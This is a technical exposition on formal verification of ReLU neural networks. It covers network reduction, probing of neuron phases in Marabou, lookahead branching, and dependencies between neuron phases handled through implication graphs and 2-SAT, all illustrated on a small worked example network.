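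If a sum still has inputs from more than one layer, the algorithm passes the values that skip a ReLU layer through that layer, using the same bias trick as before. For example, if u = 2·ReLU(z) + s, where s comes from an earlier layer and is never below −4, the algorithm can rewrite it as u = 2·ReLU(z) + ReLU(s + 4) − 4. Here s + 4 is the input to an extra, always active neuron in the same layer as z. The algorithm works backwards from the output, and each step leaves fewer ReLU layers before the sums still to be converted, so it terminates.

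The conversion works for any operation that can be built from linear maps and ReLUs. This includes max pooling, which takes the largest of several values, because max(p, q) = ReLU(p − q) + q. It does not include multiplying the outputs of two layers. The conversion also helps tools that accept only simple architectures. PRIMA, an incomplete verifier, crashed on one of the residual networks in the experiments but could process the reduced version of that network.

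### When the rewriting does not pay

REDNet can always delete inactive neurons, but it removes other neurons from a layer only if k > n. A simple safeguard is to leave the active neurons unchanged when k ≤ n. Serra and colleagues avoid the problem with an algorithm called LEO, which keeps some of the original active neurons and expresses the others in terms of them. The number it keeps is the rank of the active neurons' weight rows, which is the size of the largest set of those rows in which none is a weighted sum of the others. The rank is at most k and at most the number of values entering the layer.

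For example, if both inputs lie in [0.8, 1], then a, c and d are all active. Their weights are (1, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 0.5), and the last row is half the sum of the other two. Allowing for the biases, d = 0.5·a + 0.5·c − 2.5. LEO can therefore remove d and write f as 1.5·ReLU(a) − 0.5·ReLU(c) − 5.5. The constant −2.5 is the bias of d minus the weighted biases of a and c, as in the paper's proof. The pseudocode mistakenly has a plus sign here, which would give +0.5.

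If all the neurons left in a layer are active, LEO can also remove the entire layer by connecting the layers on either side. Serra and colleagues do not expect this to happen in practice unless the input domain is very small.

The size of the domain also affects the other savings. On handwritten-digit classifiers with two hidden layers, LEO removed no neurons when the domain was every possible image and training had used no regularisation. With a mild penalty on large weights, it removed about 19 neurons from the first layer and 11 from the second in networks with 100 neurons per layer, and accuracy was slightly higher than without the penalty. Verification queries often cover only small changes to one image, where many more neurons are stable. *Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability* (Serra, Kumar and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up to LEO, handles all the stable neurons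 of a layer at once instead of one by one, which helps with larger networks.

However, removing neurons does not always reduce computation. A neuron in a convolutional layer may depend on only a 3 × 3 patch of the image. A REDNet neuron that combines hundreds of these may depend on most of the image, so a sparse weight matrix becomes a dense one. Zhong and colleagues convert convolutions to fully connected layers before the reduction, and they note that convolutions may run faster. The identity matrices that REDNet adds are mostly zeros, so the team stored them in a sparse format in the experiments with PRIMA.

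The gain also depends on the verifier. PRIMA's bounding method takes time proportional to the cube of the layer width, so it can gain more than α,β-CROWN, whose running time depends less on the number of neurons. Branching rules that use the network's structure may choose different splits after the rewriting, and these may be better or worse. REDNet shrank the networks in the experiments by a factor of 10.6 on average, but where it removes few neurons, the time spent reducing the network can offset much of the time saved.

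Rewriting the network also introduces rounding error, because the program multiplies weight matrices in floating point, while the proof of equivalence assumes real-number arithmetic. Zhong and colleagues suggest using higher precision to reduce this error. If the verifier finds a counterexample on the reduced network, it is easy to check by running the original network on the same input, but there is no such quick check when the verifier reports that no counterexample exists.

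Some verifiers do not rewrite the network. Duong and colleagues criticise earlier methods that increased stability through training or replaced activation functions, because these methods verify a modified network. This criticism largely does not apply to REDNet, whose reduced network is equivalent to the original on the region. But a reduction made before the search cannot exploit neurons that become stable only inside a branch, which VeriStable looks for.

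### Exact and approximate reduction

Removing an unstable neuron sometimes leaves the network's output unchanged. Lahav and Katz call a neuron k-forward-redundant if replacing its ReLU with a linear function has no effect from the k-th layer after it onwards, though it may change the layers in between. They also consider neurons whose removal changes a classifier's output scores but never the winning class. These neurons can be removed for a query about the class, but not for one about the scores.

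Other methods accept an error in the output and bound it. For an unstable neuron with bounds l and u, Lahav and Katz replace ReLU(z) with the straight line that has the smallest maximum error:

u·z / (u − l) − l·u / (2·(u − l))

The error is at most −l·u / (2·(u − l)). It is small when one of the bounds is close to 0, so removing nearly stable neurons introduces the least error. For d, with bounds −2.5 and 0.5, the line is about 0.167·d + 0.208 and the error is at most 0.208.

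With this line in place of ReLU(d), the output of the example network never exceeds about 2.09 on the square, while the original reaches 2.3. A verifier that ignored the error would wrongly conclude that y ≥ 2.2 is impossible. Adding the error of 0.208 gives an upper bound of 2.3 on the original output, which proves y < 3 but leaves y ≥ 2.2 undecided.

These errors add up over many neurons, and later weights can magnify them. Lahav and Katz tried the method on the ACAS Xu networks over their full input domain, where removing only stable neurons eliminated 4.2% of all neurons. Allowing an error of 0.001 per neuron raised this to 4.6%, with a bound of 2.64 on the output error. Allowing 0.01 per neuron raised it to 4.9%, but the bound rose to 525.1. Lahav and Katz describe these bounds as far from tight, so the actual errors may be much smaller. But a verifier can rely only on the proven bound,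 and removing another 0.7% of the neurons hardly justifies a bound of 525.1.

Ladner and Althoff (2023), in *Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification*, include the error in the reduced network. Their method groups neurons whose outputs all lie within a tolerance of some common value. It then removes the group and replaces its contribution to the next layer with an interval. If it removed d, for example, f would contain an unknown number between 0 and 0.5 in place of ReLU(d). At (0, 1), f could then be anything from 1 to 1.5, although its true value is 1.

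The reduced network allows every output that the original can produce, and possibly others. If none of these outputs is unsafe, the original is safe. If some are, they may be artefacts of the reduction, so the method checks a larger network and, if necessary, the original. A reduced network remains valid on any subset of its input region, so a branch-and-bound verifier can reuse it after a split. If the tolerance and the common value are both 0, the method removes only inactive ReLUs, and the reduction is exact.

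On three networks that classify digits, Ladner and Althoff kept 5% to 15% of the neurons on average and could still verify all the images they tested. A larger tolerance does not always give a smaller network. On a ReLU network with six layers of 200 neurons, a tolerance of 0.01 left 55% of the neurons, and every image that could be verified on the original network could also be verified on the reduced one. Raising the tolerance to 0.1 still left 55%, but the share of images verified fell to 76%.

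## Fixing a phase by refuting the opposite phase

For the query y ≥ 3, the verifier could fix neuron c as active by ruling out its inactive phase. In probing, the verifier routinely uses this argument. It temporarily assumes one phase of a neuron and works briefly on the resulting query. If it proves that no counterexample exists under that assumption, it fixes the other phase.

If a probe is inconclusive, the verifier drops the assumption and moves on to the next neuron, losing only the time it spent. A split, by contrast, commits the verifier to continuing until it has closed both branches.

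### Failed literals and probing in integer programs

The idea is older than neural network verification. A SAT solver handles problems like 3-SAT, except that the requirements, called clauses, can be of any length. Its basic step is unit propagation, which makes the last option in a clause hold once the assignment so far has ruled out the others. *On Conjunctive Normal Form Satisfiability* (Freeman, 1991) describes a stronger procedure called BCP2, which gives a variable a tentative value, runs unit propagation, and sets the variable to the opposite value if a contradiction follows. BCP2 repeats this for all the variables until nothing changes.

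Freeman considered BCP2 too slow to be worth using and suggested a weaker form of propagation, such as one that stops after a fixed number of rounds. His concern about speed was reasonable. A value that leads to a contradiction in this way is now called a failed literal, and Järvisalo and Korhonen (2014), in *Conditional Lower Bounds for Failed Literals and Related Techniques*, report that testing every literal once takes time roughly quadratic in the formula's size. Repeating the test until nothing changes can take cubic time. They also prove that a substantially faster way to detect a failed literal would contradict the strong exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture about how hard SAT is.

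In integer programming, *Logical Reduction Methods in Zero-One Programming* (1981) discusses "probing", then a recent notion. *Preprocessing and Probing Techniques for Mixed Integer Programming Problems* (1994) covers both fixing 0/1 variables and the logical consequences of setting them. The same approach applies directly to ReLUs in the big-M encoding. Setting a neuron's δ to 0 assumes the neuron is inactive, and if the program then has no solution, δ must be 1.

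### Iterative propagation in Marabou

Wu and colleagues added probing to Marabou as a preprocessing step, which they call iterative propagation. It works through the undecided ReLUs as follows:

1. Choose the phase of the neuron that looks easier to refute.
2. Add that phase's constraints to the query and run the solver with a short timeout, 2 seconds in the main experiments.
3. If the solver proves that no solution exists, add the constraints of the opposite phase to the query for good. Otherwise, leave the neuron undecided.
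4. After trying every undecided neuron, start another pass if this one fixed at least one phase. Stop if it fixed none.

The phase that looks easier is the one with the smaller range of pre-activations. Wu and colleagues measure the imbalance between the two ranges with a number they call polarity:

p = (l + u) / (u − l)

A neuron's polarity lies between −1 and 1, and it is 0 when the bounds are symmetric around zero. The inactive phase has the smaller range if the polarity is positive, and the active phase does if it is negative. Neuron d has bounds −2.5 and 0.5, so its polarity is −2/3 and the verifier assumes it is active, which confines d to values between 0 and 0.5. A small range tends to give tighter bounds in later layers, which makes a quick refutation more likely but does not guarantee one.

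Polarity also guides the choice of splits, but here the preference is for balanced neurons. Splitting on a very lopsided neuron usually produces one easy branch and one nearly as hard as the original query, which divides the work poorly among processors. Marabou therefore splits on the neuron with polarity closest to 0 among the first 5% of undecided neurons, favouring early layers because more neurons depend on them. Probing is meant to fix the lopsided neurons beforehand.

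A timeout proves nothing about either phase. The assumed phase may contain a counterexample, or the solver may have needed more time to rule that phase out. If the solver finds a solution during a probe, that solution is also a counterexample to the original query, because the probe only added constraints. Wu and colleagues ignore this case because in practice it arises only for very easy queries.

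The probes are independent, so many can run at once. If all 300 ReLUs of an ACAS Xu network are undecided and every probe times out, one pass takes 600 seconds of processor time, or 75 seconds of elapsed time when eight cores share the work evenly.

### A run on the example network

To make the algorithm easy to follow by hand, this example assumes that each probe only propagates intervals forward from the inputs, and that all probes in a pass run in parallel from the same bounds. The query is y ≥ 3. Neurons a and b are stable, which leaves four neurons to try.

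| Pass | Neuron | Bounds | Polarity | Assumed phase | Upper bound on y | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | c | −1 to 1 | 0 | Inactive | 1 | Fixed as active |
| 1 | d | −2.5 to 0.5 | −0.67 | Active | 3.3 | Undecided |
| 1 | e | −0.2 to 0.8 | 0.6 | Inactive | 2.5 | Fixed as active |
| 1 | f | −3 to 2.5 | −0.09 | Active | 3.3 | Undecided |
| 2 | d | −1.5 to 0.5 | −0.5 | Active | 3.3 | Undecided |
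| 2 | f | −2 to 2.5 | 0.11 | Inactive | 0.8 | Fixed as active |

Neuron c has polarity 0, so neither phase looks easier, and the verifier happens to try the inactive one in this run. This leads to a contradiction, so the verifier fixes c as active and keeps the inequality x1 ≥ 0.

That inequality lets the second pass fix the phase of f. With x1 in [0, 1], neuron a is at least 2 instead of 1, and the lower bound on f rises from −3 to −2. The polarity of f changes sign, so the verifier now assumes that f is inactive. Then y = ReLU(e) ≤ 0.8, which is another contradiction. More generally, every phase the verifier fixes adds a constraint that holds in all counterexamples, and later probes can use it. A third pass tries d again without success, and the algorithm stops with one undecided neuron instead of four.

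The run also shows a weakness of the algorithm, which tries only one phase of each neuron per pass. If the verifier had assumed that c was active, the intervals would have allowed y up to 3.3, and c, d and f would all have stayed undecided.

Marabou does far more than this in 2 seconds and would probably solve such a small query. If a query has no counterexample, every probe succeeds given enough time, whichever phase it assumes, because adding an assumption cannot create a counterexample. The timeout therefore determines how much of the search happens during preprocessing.

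### The experiment on 680 queries

Wu and colleagues tested iterative propagation on 180 queries on ACAS Xu networks, 200 on TinyTaxiNet networks and 300 on MNIST handwritten-digit classifiers. TinyTaxiNet networks estimate an aircraft's position on a taxiway from a camera image. Each query ran on eight cores with a one-hour limit. The baseline split the input ranges on ACAS Xu and the neurons' phases on the image networks. A second pair of configurations added a direction heuristic, which uses polarity to explore the phase with the wider range first because a counterexample is more likely there.

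| Configuration | Unsatisfiable, no probing | Unsatisfiable, probing | Satisfiable, no probing | Satisfiable, probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 458 | 463 | 101 | 99 |
| With direction heuristic | 461 | 465 | 105 | 109 |

With probing added, the baseline solved two more unsatisfiable queries on TinyTaxiNet and three more on MNIST, but two fewer satisfiable queries on MNIST. The ACAS Xu counts did not change. These differences are small, and the loss on satisfiable queries may not mean much, since adding probing to the direction heuristic solved four more of them. One would still expect probing to help less when a counterexample exists, because it can never refute a phase that the counterexample uses.

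Probing slows the solver most clearly on easy queries. For one of the four ACAS Xu properties, the baseline solved 42 unsatisfiable queries in a total of 1,468 seconds, while solving the same number with probing took 3,404 seconds. The time for three satisfiable queries for that property rose from 11 seconds to 100. On the harder of these benchmarks, probing can save more time than it takes. On one of the TinyTaxiNet networks, Marabou proved 60 queries unsatisfiable in 5,932 seconds with probing, against 58 in 9,027 seconds without it. Over all the benchmarks, the version with both probing and the direction heuristic solved fewer queries at short time limits than the version with the direction heuristic alone, but more after about 500 seconds.

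Wu and colleagues also varied the timeout on a smaller set of 120 queries, with 32 cores each. With longer timeouts, the probes fixed a larger share of the ReLUs, but raising the timeout beyond 8 seconds per ReLU did not improve performance further. Fixing a neuron that takes that long may save less time in the later search than the probe used.

### Trying both phases to choose a split

If a probe in Marabou does not refute the assumed phase, the solver discards what it derived, including any phases of other neurons that the assumption forced. SAT researchers had already used such probes to choose branching variables. In *Heuristics Based on Unit Propagation for Satisfiability Problems*, Li and Anbulagan (1997) describe a solver that tries both values of a variable and measures how much each one simplifies the formula. If one value leads to a contradiction, the solver fixes the other. If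 neither does, it uses the measurements to help choose the next variable to branch on. This made the search much faster in their experiments on random formulas, and they attributed the gain mainly to better branching and only secondarily to detecting failed literals.

*Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Davis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to ReLUs. Its version for Marabou runs at the top five levels of the search tree. It selects ten candidate neurons with a quick score based on their bounds and simulates a split on each. In each phase, it propagates bounds, splits on a second neuron chosen by a faster heuristic, and propagates again. It does not run a full search in any of these branches, whereas iterative propagation calls the solver on every probe.

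Lookahead then counts how many neurons the new bounds fix. If a split fixes m neurons in one branch and n in the other, its score is m·n / (m + n + 1). Fixing nine and one gives about 0.8, while fixing five and five gives about 2.3, so balanced splits score higher. With two levels of splits, the verifier applies the formula first to the lower splits and then to their scores. It branches on the candidate with the highest result.

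After simulating a split, the Marabou version also keeps the smaller of the two lower bounds on each neuron and the larger of the two upper bounds. These bounds remain valid after the simulation because they hold in both phases of the split neuron. Suppose the bias of f in the example network were −0.5 instead of −3. Interval arithmetic would give f a lower bound of −0.5 and leave its phase undecided. But if c is inactive, a is at least 1 and ReLU(c) is 0, so f is at least 0.5. If c is active, a is at least 2 and ReLU(c) is at most 1, so f is again at least 0.5. The verifier can therefore fix f as active although both phases of c are possible, whereas iterative propagation would have to refute the inactive phase of f.

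The benefit of these deductions depends on the benchmark. Davis and colleagues ran Marabou with BaBSR, a quick branching heuristic, on 235 queries whose input regions are defined by patterns of neuron activations. Lookahead raised the number solved from 30 to 47, and it was still 47 when they switched off phase fixing, so the whole increase came from better choices of splits. On 120 queries about networks used in computer systems, Marabou solved 80 with or without lookahead, but the average time changed. Lookahead without phase fixing raised it from 127.1 to 147.6 seconds, while lookahead with phase fixing lowered it to 114.9.

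As with iterative propagation, the overhead can take up most of the running time on easy queries. With lookahead, the time for one easy query rose from 0.22 to 2.48 seconds, nearly all of it spent on lookahead. The time for a hard query fell from 538 to 66 seconds, of which lookahead took 7.

In α,β-CROWN, Davis and colleagues use lookahead only to choose splits and discard the bounds it computes. They say that phase fixing would be unsound there because the verifier's bounding method can produce looser bounds after a split than before it. That reason seems insufficient, because a loose bound is still valid, and a bound that holds in both branches holds for the whole query. Looser bounds should therefore reduce the number of deductions without making any of them wrong. Even without phase fixing, lookahead gave average speedups of 15% to 24% over α,β-CROWN's existing heuristic, filtered smart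 branching, on unsatisfiable queries that needed branch-and-bound. Filtered smart branching already simulates one split on each of a short list of candidates.

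## Implications between the phases of two neurons

A probe that fails to refute a phase may still show that this phase implies the phases of other neurons. In the example network, if c is inactive, then d and e are inactive too. This holds for any query on the square. A verifier can keep each implication from one neuron's phase to another's as a dependency.

### When a dependency holds

Kouvaros and Lomuscio define dependencies relative to the set X of inputs under consideration. Phase t of neuron q depends on phase s of neuron p if every input in X that puts p in phase s also puts q in phase t. Inside a branch, X contains only the inputs that match the phases assumed so far. If the verifier also uses the output condition, X contains only counterexamples.

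Assuming more phases can therefore create dependencies. For example, three neurons p, q and r may have pre-activations x1, x2 and x1 + x2. On the whole square, q can be active while r is inactive, for instance at (−1, 0.5). But in the branch where p is active, q being active implies that r is active, because the sum of two non-negative numbers is non-negative.

Shrinking the input region can also add dependencies. In the half of the square where x2 ≥ 0, the example network gains the dependency "c active implies f active", since f is then x2 + ReLU(d). Enlarging the region can remove dependencies. If x2 could be as large as 4, the input (−0.5, 4) would make d active while c is inactive.

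A dependency found for one query stays valid for any stricter query on the same network. This follows from a lemma in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, by which an impossible combination of phases remains impossible when the input region shrinks, the output condition tightens, or both.

Botoeva and colleagues, who introduced the idea, define it less precisely. Their formal definition relates two neurons if fixing the first also fixes the second, without specifying the phases. Taken literally, this would require both phases of the first neuron to fix the second. But the paper's example uses only one phase of the first neuron, as does each of the four kinds of dependency that its method computes.

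### Four kinds, each with a contrapositive

Each dependency rules out one combination of two phases, so it is equivalent to a clause with two parts.

| Dependency | Combination ruled out | Clause | Contrapositive |
|---|---|---|---|
| p active implies q active | p active, q inactive | p inactive or q active | q inactive implies p inactive |
| p active implies q inactive | p active, q active | p inactive or q inactive | q active implies p inactive |
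| p inactive implies q active | p inactive, q inactive | p active or q active | q inactive implies p active |
| p inactive implies q inactive | p inactive, q active | p active or q inactive | q active implies p active |

The example network has dependencies of the first and last kinds, such as "d active implies e active" and "c inactive implies e inactive". For the second kind, consider neurons with pre-activations x1 − 0.5 and −x1, which can never both be active. Botoeva and colleagues illustrate the third kind with a neuron whose pre-activation is ReLU(p) − ReLU(q). If q is inactive, this is at least 0, so the neuron is active. (The figure's caption mistakenly says inactive.)

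*Exact enumeration of satisfiable 2-SAT formulae* (2021) notes that a two-part clause is equivalent to either of its implications and also to both together. A verifier that has proved a dependency therefore gets the contrapositive without further calculation. If it has proved that "c inactive implies e inactive", where c is in the first layer and e in the second, it can also deduce backward through the network that c is active whenever e is. For the query y ≥ 3, bounds passed back from the output already show that e is active, so c must be active too, and the verifier doesn't have to refute the inactive phase of c separately.

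The contrapositive of a dependency can fail when a pre-activation is exactly 0, because the neuron can then be treated as either active or inactive. Suppose x2 is fixed at 0, so that f equals x1 when x1 is negative and 0 otherwise. Then "c active implies f active" holds, because f = 0 counts as active. But the upper bound on f is 0, so a verifier might also fix f as inactive, which is harmless on its own. Applying the contrapositive would then make c inactive and discard every input with x1 > 0, including all the counterexamples for the query y ≥ 0.5. One remedy is to accept "p active implies q active" only if p being active forces the pre-activation of q to be strictly positive.

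### Counting the configurations removed

A dependency between two neurons rules out one of their four phase combinations and leaves the other n − 2 neurons free. Botoeva and colleagues calculate that it therefore removes 2^(n−2) of the 2^n configurations, or a quarter.

Two dependencies often remove fewer than twice as many configurations as one, because some configurations violate both. With a and b fixed, the example has 16 configurations. The dependency "c inactive implies d inactive" removes the four in which c is inactive and d is active, and "c inactive implies e inactive" removes the four in which c is inactive and e is active. The two configurations in which c is inactive and both d and e are active belong to both groups, so the dependencies remove six in total.

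| Dependency added | Newly removed | Configurations left |
|---|---|---|
| c inactive implies d inactive | 4 | 12 |
| c inactive implies e inactive | 2 | 10 |
| d active implies e active | 2 | 8 |
| d active implies f active | 1 | 7 |

The last two dependencies hold because d can be active only if x1 ≥ 0.5 and x2 ≥ 0. In that case, e is at least 0.3, and f = x2 + ReLU(d) is at least 0.

No further dependency on the square could remove any of the seven remaining configurations, because each one occurs at some input:

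| Input (x1, x2) | c | d | e | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −1) | inactive | inactive | inactive | inactive |
| (−0.5, 1) | inactive | inactive | inactive | active |
| (0.1, −1) | active | inactive | inactive | inactive |
| (0.1, 1) | active | inactive | inactive | active |
| (1, −1) | active | inactive | active | inactive |
| (0.5, 0.5) | active | inactive | active | active |
| (1, 1) | active | active | active | active |

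Multiplying the number of configurations by three quarters for each dependency gives about five, which is too few. That rule is exact when the dependencies have no neurons in common, in which case two of them remove 7/16 of the configurations. Two dependencies that start from the same phase and lead to different neurons remove 6/16. Two that form a chain, such as "c inactive implies e inactive" and "e inactive implies d inactive", remove 8/16 because no configuration violates both. Violating the first requires e to be active, and violating the second requires e to be inactive.

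### How Planet infers phases after each decision

Ehlers's verifier Planet used such implications before Botoeva and colleagues named them. Whenever its SAT solver assumes a phase, Planet propagates bounds forwards and backwards through the network and checks whether they fix the phases of other neurons.

Ehlers gives an example with two ReLUs, r1 and r2, that feed a max-pooling neuron m, which outputs the larger of its inputs. The output of r1 lies between 0 and 1.5, and that of r2 between 0.1 and 2. If the solver assumes that r1 is inactive, the output of r1 is 0, so m must take its value from r2. The solver can also use bounds on a neuron's output to infer bounds on its inputs. If the output of m has to lie between 0.5 and 0.7 and r1 is inactive, only r2 can supply that value, so r2 must be active. In this example, the lower bound of 0.1 on r2 already proves that r2 is active, but the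 argument would also work if that bound were 0.

One such pass takes time proportional to the size of the network and is considerably faster than solving a linear program. Ehlers compares it to unit propagation, and Planet alternates between the two. After unit propagation applies the solver's clauses, the bounds may imply more phases, which Planet adds to the solver as clauses. Planet solves a linear program only when this process finds nothing new. By then more phases are fixed, which makes the linear approximation tighter.

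In the running example, suppose the solver assumes that d is active. Since d = x1 + 0.5·x2 − 1, propagating d ≥ 0 backwards gives x1 ≥ 0.5 and x2 ≥ 0. Propagating these bounds forwards gives c ≥ 0.5 and e ≥ 0.3, so both are active. Interval arithmetic gives f a lower bound of 3.5 − 1 + 0 − 3 = −0.5, which leaves its phase undecided even though f is active for all these inputs. Replacing ReLU(a) and ReLU(c) with their linear expressions turns f into x2 + ReLU(d). Its lower bound is now 0, so the verifier can fix f as active.

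### Inferring implications on demand or storing them

A verifier that infers phases only when it needs them does not have to search for dependencies in advance. It can also use several assumed phases at once, whereas a list of dependencies records only what a single phase implies. But it may repeat the same calculation in many branches.

It can also miss contrapositives. Replacing ReLU(a) with its linear expression gives f = x1 + x2 − ReLU(c) + ReLU(d). If the solver assumes that f is inactive, interval bounds show only that ReLU(d) ≤ 3, which does not determine the phase of d. But the same kind of bounds proved that f is active whenever d is. A verifier that had stored that implication as a clause would immediately conclude that d is inactive.

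With an explicit list of implications, the verifier can also look up what a phase would imply before assuming it, which helps in choosing splits. The lookahead method of Davis and colleagues gets similar information by simulating splits, but it has to repeat the simulations at the next node of the search.

Many verifiers combine stored clauses with inference on demand. In NeuralSAT, as Duong and colleagues describe it, one component propagates phases through clauses and another uses linear programming and bounds to check the assumed phases against the network. The version of Marabou in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* first propagates bounds at each node of the search. If this doesn't settle the node, Marabou passes the known phases to a SAT solver that holds clauses from earlier queries, and any phases the solver deduces become new bounds.

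A complete list of implications could be long. Each pair of neurons has four possible two-part clauses, so the 300 ReLUs of an ACAS Xu network have 179,400. General MILP solvers store such relations between 0/1 variables in a conflict graph, where an edge joins two values that cannot occur together. *Preprocessing and Cutting Planes with Conflict Graphs* (Brito and Santos, 2019) describes how to save memory by storing some conflicts in groups. For example, if at most one of 100 variables can be 1, one group replaces 4,950 edges.

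### The implication graph

To combine dependencies, a verifier can arrange them in a graph with two vertices for each neuron, one per phase, and an arrow for each implication. Kouvaros and Lomuscio call this a dependency graph, and their verifier uses it to choose splits. The four clauses in the example give eight arrows:

- c inactive → d inactive, and d active → c active
- c inactive → e inactive, and e active → c active
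- d active → e active, and e inactive → d inactive
- d active → f active, and f inactive → d inactive

Chaining implications gives further ones. Here, the first dependency on the list follows from "c inactive → e inactive → d inactive", so it is redundant, and the list would still allow seven configurations without it. Storing it can still be worthwhile because the verifier can then deduce in one step that d is inactive when c is.

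Arrows can also show that two neurons always have the same phase or always have opposite ones. If "p active implies q active" and "q active implies p active" both hold, the contrapositives cover the inactive phases, so p and q always have the same phase, as with pre-activations x1 and 2·x1. The same is true of longer cycles in the graph, so if p active implies q active, q active implies r active, and r active implies p active, all three neurons have the same phase. Two neurons with pre-activations x1 and −x1 have opposite phases except at x1 = 0, where both output 0. Either relation between two neurons halves the number of configurations.

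Sometimes a chain leads from a phase to its own opposite, in which case that phase is impossible. Consider again the variant of the example in which the bias of f is −0.5. There, f is active whether c is active or inactive. The contrapositive of "c inactive implies f active" is "f inactive implies c active", and "c active implies f active" completes the chain:

f inactive → c active → f active

So f cannot be inactive, and the verifier can fix it as active. This deduction from the graph corresponds to the one Davis and colleagues make by comparing the bounds from both halves of a simulated split. If another chain of implications led from f being active to f being inactive, neither phase would be possible and the branch would contain no counterexample.

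A phase is also impossible if its chains lead to both phases of some other neuron. Suppose p active implies both q active and q inactive. The contrapositive of the second implication is "q active implies p inactive", so a chain runs from p active through q active to p inactive. Kouvaros and Lomuscio use this test to discard subproblems.

The MILP solver SCIP applies similar rules to pairs of 0/1 variables. As Achterberg, in *presol_implics.c*, implements them, the solver compares the stored consequences of x = 0 and x = 1 for another variable y:

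- If both imply the same value of y, it fixes y at that value.
- If x = 0 implies y = 0 and x = 1 implies y = 1, it replaces y with x.
- If x = 0 implies y = 1 and x = 1 implies y = 0, it replaces y with 1 − x.

The second rule would let two ReLUs that are always in the same phase share one binary variable δ in the big-M encoding. Each neuron would keep its own pre-activation, output and inequalities, because neurons in the same phase can have different outputs.

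### The connection to 2-SAT

Deciding whether some configuration satisfies a list of two-part clauses is the 2-SAT problem, which is much easier than 3-SAT. *A Linear-Time Algorithm for Testing the Truth of Certain Quantified Boolean Formulas* (Aspvall, Plass and Tarjan, 1979) solves it with the implication graph, in time proportional to the number of variables plus the number of clauses. The same graph can include a phase that is already fixed. If c is known to be active, for example, the method would write this as the clause "c active or c active" and add an arrow from c inactive to c active.

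The algorithm divides the graph into strong components, which are the largest groups of vertices that can all reach one another along the arrows. The phases in a component must all hold or all fail. If a component contains both phases of a neuron, the clauses have no solution.

Otherwise, the algorithm constructs a solution. It processes each component after all the components its arrows lead to. If a component has no truth value yet, the algorithm makes all its phases true and the opposite phases false. Aspvall and colleagues prove that no arrow then leads from a true phase to a false one. In the example, every component is a single phase. The algorithm can make c active, d inactive and f active, and then choose either phase for e. Both resulting configurations occur in the table of inputs above.

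In general, though, a configuration that satisfies every dependency may match no input. On the whole square, the neurons with pre-activations x1, x2 and x1 + x2 have no dependencies, because any two of them can take every combination of phases. The 2-SAT algorithm would therefore accept the configuration in which the first two are active and the third is inactive, although no input produces it. The verifier can check the stored clauses for consistency in linear time, but it still needs linear programs or bounds to check whether a configuration is attainable.

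Finding the dependencies is also hard. Brito and Santos note that discovering every conflicting pair of values in a 0/1 program is NP-hard, so solvers usually store only some of these pairs. The same difficulty arises for ReLU networks. Suppose it is hard to decide whether a neuron q is always inactive, and let p be a neuron whose pre-activation is an extra input, ranging over [−1, 1], that does not affect q. Then "p active implies q inactive" holds exactly when q is always inactive, so testing this dependency is as hard as testing whether q is stable.

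Brito and Santos's fast method finds conflicts by examining, one at a time, constraints that contain only 0/1 variables. In the big-M encoding, no inequality contains the δ variables of two neurons, so this method would find no dependencies between ReLUs. A verifier has to look for them in the network's weights and bounds instead.

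## Detecting dependencies within a layer and between layers

Botoeva and colleagues find dependencies with two tests that use only weights and bounds. One compares two unstable neurons in the same layer, and the other compares an unstable neuron with one in the next layer. On the example network, the tests find "c inactive implies d inactive" and "c inactive implies e inactive", but they miss "d active implies e active" and "d active implies f active".

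The paper also claims that an active neuron never forces the phase of a neuron in the next layer, and that the dependencies between consecutive layers imply all dependencies between layers further apart. These claims would make further tests unnecessary, but neither is true of every ReLU network.

### Two neurons in the same layer

Most bounding methods treat the neurons of a layer one at a time. As *A Primer on Multi-Neuron Relaxation-based Adversarial Robustness Certification* (2021) explains, this loses the correlations between them. For c and d, the separate bounds of −1 to 1 and −2.5 to 0.5 allow all four combinations of phases. But with c plotted horizontally and d vertically, the pairs that occur on the square fill a parallelogram with corners (−1, −2.5), (−1, −1.5), (1, −0.5) and (1, 0.5). This parallelogram does not enter the upper left quadrant, where c is negative and d is positive.

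The same-layer test detects an empty quadrant for neurons p and q by computing bounds only on the two axes, for p over the inputs where q = 0 and for q over the inputs where p = 0. The signs of these bounds then give the dependency by the paper's Lemma 1.

| p where q = 0 | q where p = 0 | Combination that never occurs | Dependency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always negative | Always negative | p ≥ 0 and q ≥ 0 | p active implies q inactive |
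| Always positive | Always positive | p ≤ 0 and q ≤ 0 | p inactive implies q active |
| Always negative | Always positive | p ≥ 0 and q ≤ 0 | p active implies q active |
| Always positive | Always negative | p ≤ 0 and q ≥ 0 | p inactive implies q inactive |

For c and d, the calculation is short:

- Where d = 0, x1 equals 1 − 0.5·x2. Since x2 is at most 1, c = x1 is at least 0.5.
- Where c = 0, x1 is 0, so d = 0.5·x2 − 1, which lies between −1.5 and −0.5.

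So c is positive wherever d = 0, and d is negative wherever c = 0. By the last row of the table, d is inactive whenever c is inactive.

### Why the signs are enough

Two lines can rule out a whole quadrant because the input region is convex and p and q change at a constant rate along any straight segment in it. Convexity means that the segment between any two points of the region stays inside the region.

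For the last row of the table, suppose for contradiction that some input A has p ≤ 0 and q ≥ 0. If q were 0 at A, p would have to be positive, and if p were 0, q would have to be negative. Both cases contradict the assumption, so p is negative and q is positive at A.

Since q is unstable, some input B makes it negative. On the line from A to B, q falls from positive to negative and reaches 0 at a point M. p is positive at M, because it is positive wherever q = 0. But p is negative at A, so it equals 0 somewhere between A and M, where q is still positive. This contradicts the condition that q is negative wherever p = 0. The other three rows follow by changing the sign of p, q or both.

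Conversely, if no input has p ≤ 0 and q ≥ 0, then p is positive wherever q = 0, and q is negative wherever p = 0. The test therefore finds every such strict dependency in the first layer when the bounds are exact.

The inequalities must be strict. If neurons p and q have pre-activations x1 and −x1, both are 0 at x1 = 0, so a test that accepted 0 as either sign would report all four dependencies, including the false "p active implies q active". The strict test avoids this error but misses some true dependencies. For example, neurons with pre-activations x1 and 2·x1 always have the same phase, but the test finds no dependency between them because both pre-activations are 0 at x1 = 0.

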